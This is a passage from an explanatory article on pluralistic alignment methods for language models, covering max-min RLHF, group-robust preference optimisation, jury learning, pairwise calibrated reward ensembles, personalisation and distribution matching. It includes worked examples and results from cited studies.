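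The larger experiment used Tulu2-7B and three pairs of simulated groups. Max-min training beat the untrained model for the minority in 56% to 60% of comparisons. Ordinary RLHF did so in 45% to 46% when one group outnumbered the other ten to one, and in 52% to 54% when raters were evenly divided. The evenly divided runs are the fairer comparison, because the paper describes the raters in its max-min runs as evenly divided too. With 50 test prompts, each of these figures has a margin of error of about 14 points.

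Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, repeated the film review experiment with minorities of different sizes and found that, under max-min training, the minority had to supply about 20% of the data before its results came close to the majority's. Their explanation is that each reward model learns only from its own group's comparisons, and the bound on its error shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons.

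Mukherjee and colleagues propose a reward model with one layer trained on everyone's ratings and a small separate part for each group. They compared it with max-min training on two tasks, film reviews and mathematics problems where the minority wanted detailed, step-by-step explanations. The table shows the minority's average score for the trained policy's outputs.

| Minority's share of the data | Reviews, max-min | Reviews, shared layer | Mathematics, max-min | Mathematics, shared layer |
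|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | Not tested | Not tested | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

The shared layer helps most when the minority is small, but separate models do better in mathematics once the minority reaches 15%. The researchers gave both groups a preference in common, such as correct answers in mathematics, and the shared layer takes advantage of such overlap. Max-min training also did worse when the minority supplied 5% of the data than when it supplied 1%, so something besides group size affected the scores. *MPO* (2025) adds the practical objection that training several reward models and balancing them during reinforcement learning takes a lot of computation and is unstable.

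### Group-robust preference optimisation

*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) applies the worst-group idea to DPO, so it needs no separate reward models. The method minimises the largest DPO loss of any group. After each sample from a group, it multiplies that group's weight by an amount that grows with the loss, rescales the weights to add up to one, and updates the policy in proportion to the new weight. If two groups start with equal weights and have losses of 0.4 and 0.9, one update for each (with a step size of 1) changes the weights to 38% and 62%. A group whose loss stays high therefore has more and more influence on training.

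The method also puts the group's name in the prompt, so the policy can answer each group differently. Max-min training is instead meant to produce one policy that every group can accept.

Ramesh and colleagues trained the small language model Gemma-2B on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, using the IPO-based version of their method. Compared with ordinary IPO, their method improved results for the worst-predicted country and narrowed the gap between countries. However, for every question they recorded a country's most popular answer as the winner and a random other answer as the loser. The model therefore learned only the most popular answers in each country, so this training protects countries that make up little of the data but not minorities within a country.

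Ramesh and colleagues also compared worst-group training with importance sampling, which weights each group by the inverse of its share of the data. In simulations, importance sampling helped when groups differed mainly in size, but it had no effect when groups were the same size but some were harder to learn. Worst-group training helped in both cases. They acknowledge that worst-group training offers little when groups are similar in size and difficulty, and that it can lower average performance. They suggest a compromise objective that mixes the average with the worst case.

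### Which group counts as worst off

Adding a constant to every score in a Bradley–Terry model doesn't change its predictions, so the votes can't be used to tell which constant is right. But the constant can change the result of max-min training. In the example with answers A and B, the policy gives A 40% of the time. If the developer subtracts one point from each of the minority's scores, A's frequency falls to 20%, and if the developer subtracts two points, it falls to zero.

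Doubling the minority's scores, as if its members cared twice as much, gives the minority its preferred answer less often. A's frequency rises to 57% because the algorithm treats the higher scores as a sign that the group is already doing well.

Measuring each group's gain over the starting model removes the arbitrary constant. But in this example one group can gain only if the other loses, so the max-min policy would produce the same mixture as the starting model. The starting model's training text would then determine how the dispute is resolved.

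Noise can also make a group look worse off than it is. If members of a group split 60–40 on every pair, no model can bring the average loss on their votes below 0.67, whereas the minimum for a group that splits 90–10 is 0.33. A method that targets the largest loss can go on favouring the more divided group after it has learned all it can from that group's votes. Mukherjee and colleagues prove a related result, that in max-min training the worst-off group is the one whose ideal policy spreads its probability most widely over outputs. The result holds only if the groups' scores share a zero point, because adding a constant to one group's scores can make it the worst off without changing its ideal policy.

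Small groups add estimation error. If 20 groups are equally well served and each group's estimated score has a standard error of 0.2, the lowest estimate will be about 0.37 too low on average, and training will concentrate on that group because of the error. Setting a minimum group size limits this problem but ignores groups that fall below it.

Someone also has to choose the groups, and a choice that seems reasonable can hide a disagreement completely. Suppose there are four groups of equal size, and short answers are preferred by 70% of younger women and 70% of older men, but only 30% of older women and 30% of younger men. Men and women would then each split 50–50, as would younger and older people, so max-min training by sex or by age would have no group difference to correct. Defining groups by every combination of traits would reveal the pattern, but ten yes-or-no traits produce 1,024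 combinations, most of them with too few raters to study.

If raters are clustered by their votes, the developer doesn't have to choose which traits define the groups, but still has to choose the number of clusters. A cluster may also contain people who share a misconception or vote carelessly, and max-min training would protect it like any other group.

### Different answers for different groups

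A single policy can serve several groups better if its answers can depend on the user's group. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) gives an example with two equally common types of user who prefer different answers. Each type gets a benefit of 1 from its preferred answer and 0 from the other. Any policy that uses the same mixture of the two answers for everyone gives an average benefit of one half, while a policy that gives each type its preferred answer gives everyone a benefit of 1.

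Their method needs only one comparison from each person and allows groups to overlap. It maintains a distribution over answers for every group, and a user who belongs to several groups receives a weighted mixture of their distributions. The method judges its results for each group against the best fixed mixture for that group, so it doesn't have to compare one group's benefits with another's, though it still compares people within a group. If η is the multiplier from the distortion bounds for voting rules, each group's worst-case distortion approaches

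$$\frac{\eta}{2} \times \frac{e^{\eta}+1}{e^{\eta}-1}$$

as comparisons accumulate. With η = 4, a different fixed mixture could give a group up to 2.07 times the benefit. The bound is much better when nearly everyone in a group has the same favourite answer. The number of groups hardly affects the amount of data required, but the developer must name them in advance, and the main error term for a group with 1% of users is ten times as large as for the whole population.

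Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, using six overlapping groups defined by traits such as age, expertise and working from home. They simulated one comparison per person and measured benefit using the ratings of people left out of training. Distortion for the worst-served group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning, which served everyone the same mixture. Serving all four coffees equally often, without any training, gave 1.12. Learning from the whole population had therefore made results worse for some groups, and most of the new method's advantage over Nash learning came from avoiding that harm. The researchers had seen some of the data before they chose the groups.

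### Choosing the panel after training

Gordon and colleagues introduced jury learning in 2022 for tasks such as deciding whether an online comment is toxic. A model learns to predict how each rater would label an item. The developer then specifies the make-up of a panel, and the system selects matching raters, predicts their votes and combines them.

The remark that 80% of the targeted group and 30% of other people call harmful would get an expected 4.1 votes for "harmful" from a panel of 12 with one seat for the targeted group. With six seats for that group, it would get 6.6, a majority. The arithmetic is the same as for group weighting, but the developer has to state who sits on the panel and can change the panel without retraining the model. A forum for teenagers and a medical forum could use different panels drawn from the same raters.

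People using jury learning still have to choose the panel's makeup, and its predictions depend on having enough votes from each rater. The simulated jurors also never see the case. Even if a real panel with the same members would have some authority to decide, a prediction of their votes doesn't obviously have the same authority, because none of them has agreed to the result or had a chance to discuss it.

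### Pairwise calibration

All the methods so far need to know which votes came from the same rater or group. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* proposes a method that needs only the share of votes on each pair. It trains a small set of reward models $r_1, \dots, r_k$ with weights $\alpha_j$ that add up to one, and lets them vote. The predicted share who prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$ is the total weight of the models that score $y_1$ higher:

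$$\hat p(x,y_1,y_2) = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \alpha_j\, \mathbb{1}\big[r_j(x,y_1) > r_j(x,y_2)\big]$$

The set is ε-pairwise calibrated when the average of $(\hat p - p^*)^2$ over prompts and pairs of responses is at most ε, where $p^*$ is the true share of people.

Suppose three reward models have weights of 35%, 25% and 40%. The models with 35% and 25% score the short necklace answer higher, so the predicted share is 60%, which matches a population that splits 60–40. On the question about disciplining a pet, the models with 35% and 40% score the answer that lists methods higher, so the predicted share is 75%. If the true share is 70%, the squared error is 0.0025. A single reward model that picks a winner predicts either 0% or 100%, so its squared error would be at least 0.16 on the necklace question and 0.09 on the pet question.

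Training a separate policy on each reward model keeps the minority's answer available. Each policy may give the answer its reward model scores highest almost every time, but the developer can still choose between policies or sample them in proportion to the weight assigned to each.

The paper proves that a set of about 1/ε reward models, up to a constant factor, can always achieve an error of ε. The reasoning is like that of an opinion poll: if the developer could copy the preferences of *k* people drawn at random, the expected squared error on any pair would be at most 1/(4*k*). Copying 25 people would therefore be enough for a squared error of 0.01, or about ten percentage points on a typical pair. The proof shows that such a set exists but not how to find it. Finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally intractable in general, even for a single prompt with known vote shares.

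Another theorem limits the total weight of outliers, meaning reward models with extreme views, but the limit is weak when people are deeply divided. Whether a model counts as an outlier depends on how often it disagrees with a randomly chosen person, relative to the best possible model. In MultiPref, the majority averages 63% of raters, so even the best model disagrees with people about 37% of the time. If an outlier is a model that disagrees at least 2.5 times as often as that, it must disagree with people on more than 92% of pairs, and the theorem still allows such models up to two thirds of the total weight.

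To build a set in practice, the researchers train one reward model on soft labels, train the next on the remaining errors, and readjust the weights after each addition. They tested sets of up to eight models on MultiPref, HelpSteer2, Reddit summaries and PersonalLLM, whose preferences come from other models instead of people. On unseen prompts, sets of two to four reward models usually had a lower calibration error than any single model that picks winners could achieve, and the gains levelled off at about six models.

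That standard is easy to beat on contested pairs. Two equally weighted reward models that always disagree predict 50% for every pair. On a 60–40 split, their error is 0.01, far below the single model's 0.16. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model trained on soft labels can also predict 60%, so comparing the set with that model's probabilities would be more informative. Unlike a single Bradley–Terry model, though, the set provides more than one ranking of the outputs. On MultiPref, the correlation between two members' rankings ranged from −0.33 to 0.69.

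The models in a calibrated set need not match real points of view. If 60% of people prefer short answers and 60% prefer formal ones, the share who want both could be anywhere from 20% to 60%, and vote shares on separate pairs aren't enough to determine the exact figure. A calibrated set could therefore include a model with a combination of tastes that nobody has. The researchers acknowledge that pairwise votes can't show the true mix of preferences, or how many people would rank an answer first among several.

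### Personal answers and matched distributions

Personalisation adapts a model to each user rather than to groups of users. The position paper *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) argues that an averaged reward serves an "average user" who may not exist. Developers can store a numerical profile of each user, train a small set of extra parameters for each one, or put the user's past conversations in the prompt. Gârbacea claims that personalisation, within safety limits that apply to everyone, serves people with minority preferences better without serving the majority worse.

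That claim depends on the system accurately predicting what each user wants. If 60% of users prefer short answers, a system that predicts correctly for 75% of users does better than one that always gives a short answer, but a system that predicts correctly for 55% does worse. For a new user, the default may be the better choice until the system has more data, or the system can ask them what they prefer.

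Distribution matching instead aims to reproduce how a whole population divides. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, trained a model with about a billion parameters on US survey questions, using the share of people who chose each option as the target. Jo measured how far, on average, the model's probability would have to move along the scale of options to match the real answers. This distance was 0.22 for the original model and 0.13 for the trained model on questions it hadn't seen. Adjusting the randomness of the original model's answers by the same amount for every question reduced it only to 0.17.

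The method worked less well on open questions from the game show *Family Feud*, such as one where 100 people name something to read besides books. On unseen questions, training reduced the mismatch by seven percentage points, to 67%. Jo also warns that training changed the models in unpredictable ways, including a loss of creative ability after training on the game show.

A distribution-matching system suits a researcher who wants to predict survey results but, like preference matching, it gives many users an answer they don't want. A personalised system gives each user what they want but doesn't show what the public as a whole thinks.

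### When one rule has to serve everyone

A system can keep several answers when the choice mainly affects the person who asks. Users can have different defaults for length, tone or technical detail, and a single response can sometimes include both answers, such as the two dates for Malaysia's independence. For open-ended advice, *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* suggests showing the outputs of several policies side by side or combining them into one statement.

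A shared rule is unavoidable when people have to live with the same result. A forum either removes a comment or leaves it up, and a company has one policy on whether its system reveals private addresses. A shared rule is also needed when following the user's preference would harm others, such as a pet whose owner wants to discipline it physically. Gârbacea's universal safety limits are shared rules, and setting them raises the same questions about whose votes count.

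Factual answers also have to be the same for everyone, and group-specific training can make them worse. Suppose 90% of one group recognise the correct algorithm for finding a generator, but only 30% of an equally large group do. A pooled reward model favours the correct answer by 60% to 40%. A separate reward model for the less informed group scores the wrong answer 0.85 points higher, and max-min training could treat correct answers as serving that group badly.

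Brodkey and colleagues' second experiment shows that these methods do little to protect against false answers. A language model played people of different ages, education and tastes, and rated six explanations of why the sky is blue, two of which were false. The new method again did best for the worst-served group, but it doesn't check whether an explanation is true. The ratings counted against the false explanations only because the simulated people rarely liked them most.

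A developer can avoid the problem by using evidence to decide the content first, then adapting only the presentation. An expert and a beginner may need different explanations of the same dose, and which law applies may depend on the user's country. Those differences come from the user's situation, not from what the user would like to be true.

The confidence an answer expresses is part of its content, so it should not change to suit the user. Gârbacea treats a preference for confident assertions as a legitimate individual value, but a diagnosis with a 60% chance of being right becomes misleading if the system states it as certain to please a user who dislikes hedging. Developers can test for this by asking the same factual question under many user profiles. The vocabulary and length may change, but the answer and its stated probability should not.
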